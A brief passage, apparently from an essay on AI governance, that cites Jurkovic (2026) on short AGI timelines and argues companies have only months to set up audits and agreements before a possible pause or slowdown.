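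The objection also assumes that the endgame is some way off. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during that period, avoiding a catastrophe will often require a pause or a severe slowdown within the next six to 12 months. If he is right, companies have only a few months to set up the audits and agreements they would need, and little reason to save their leads for later.
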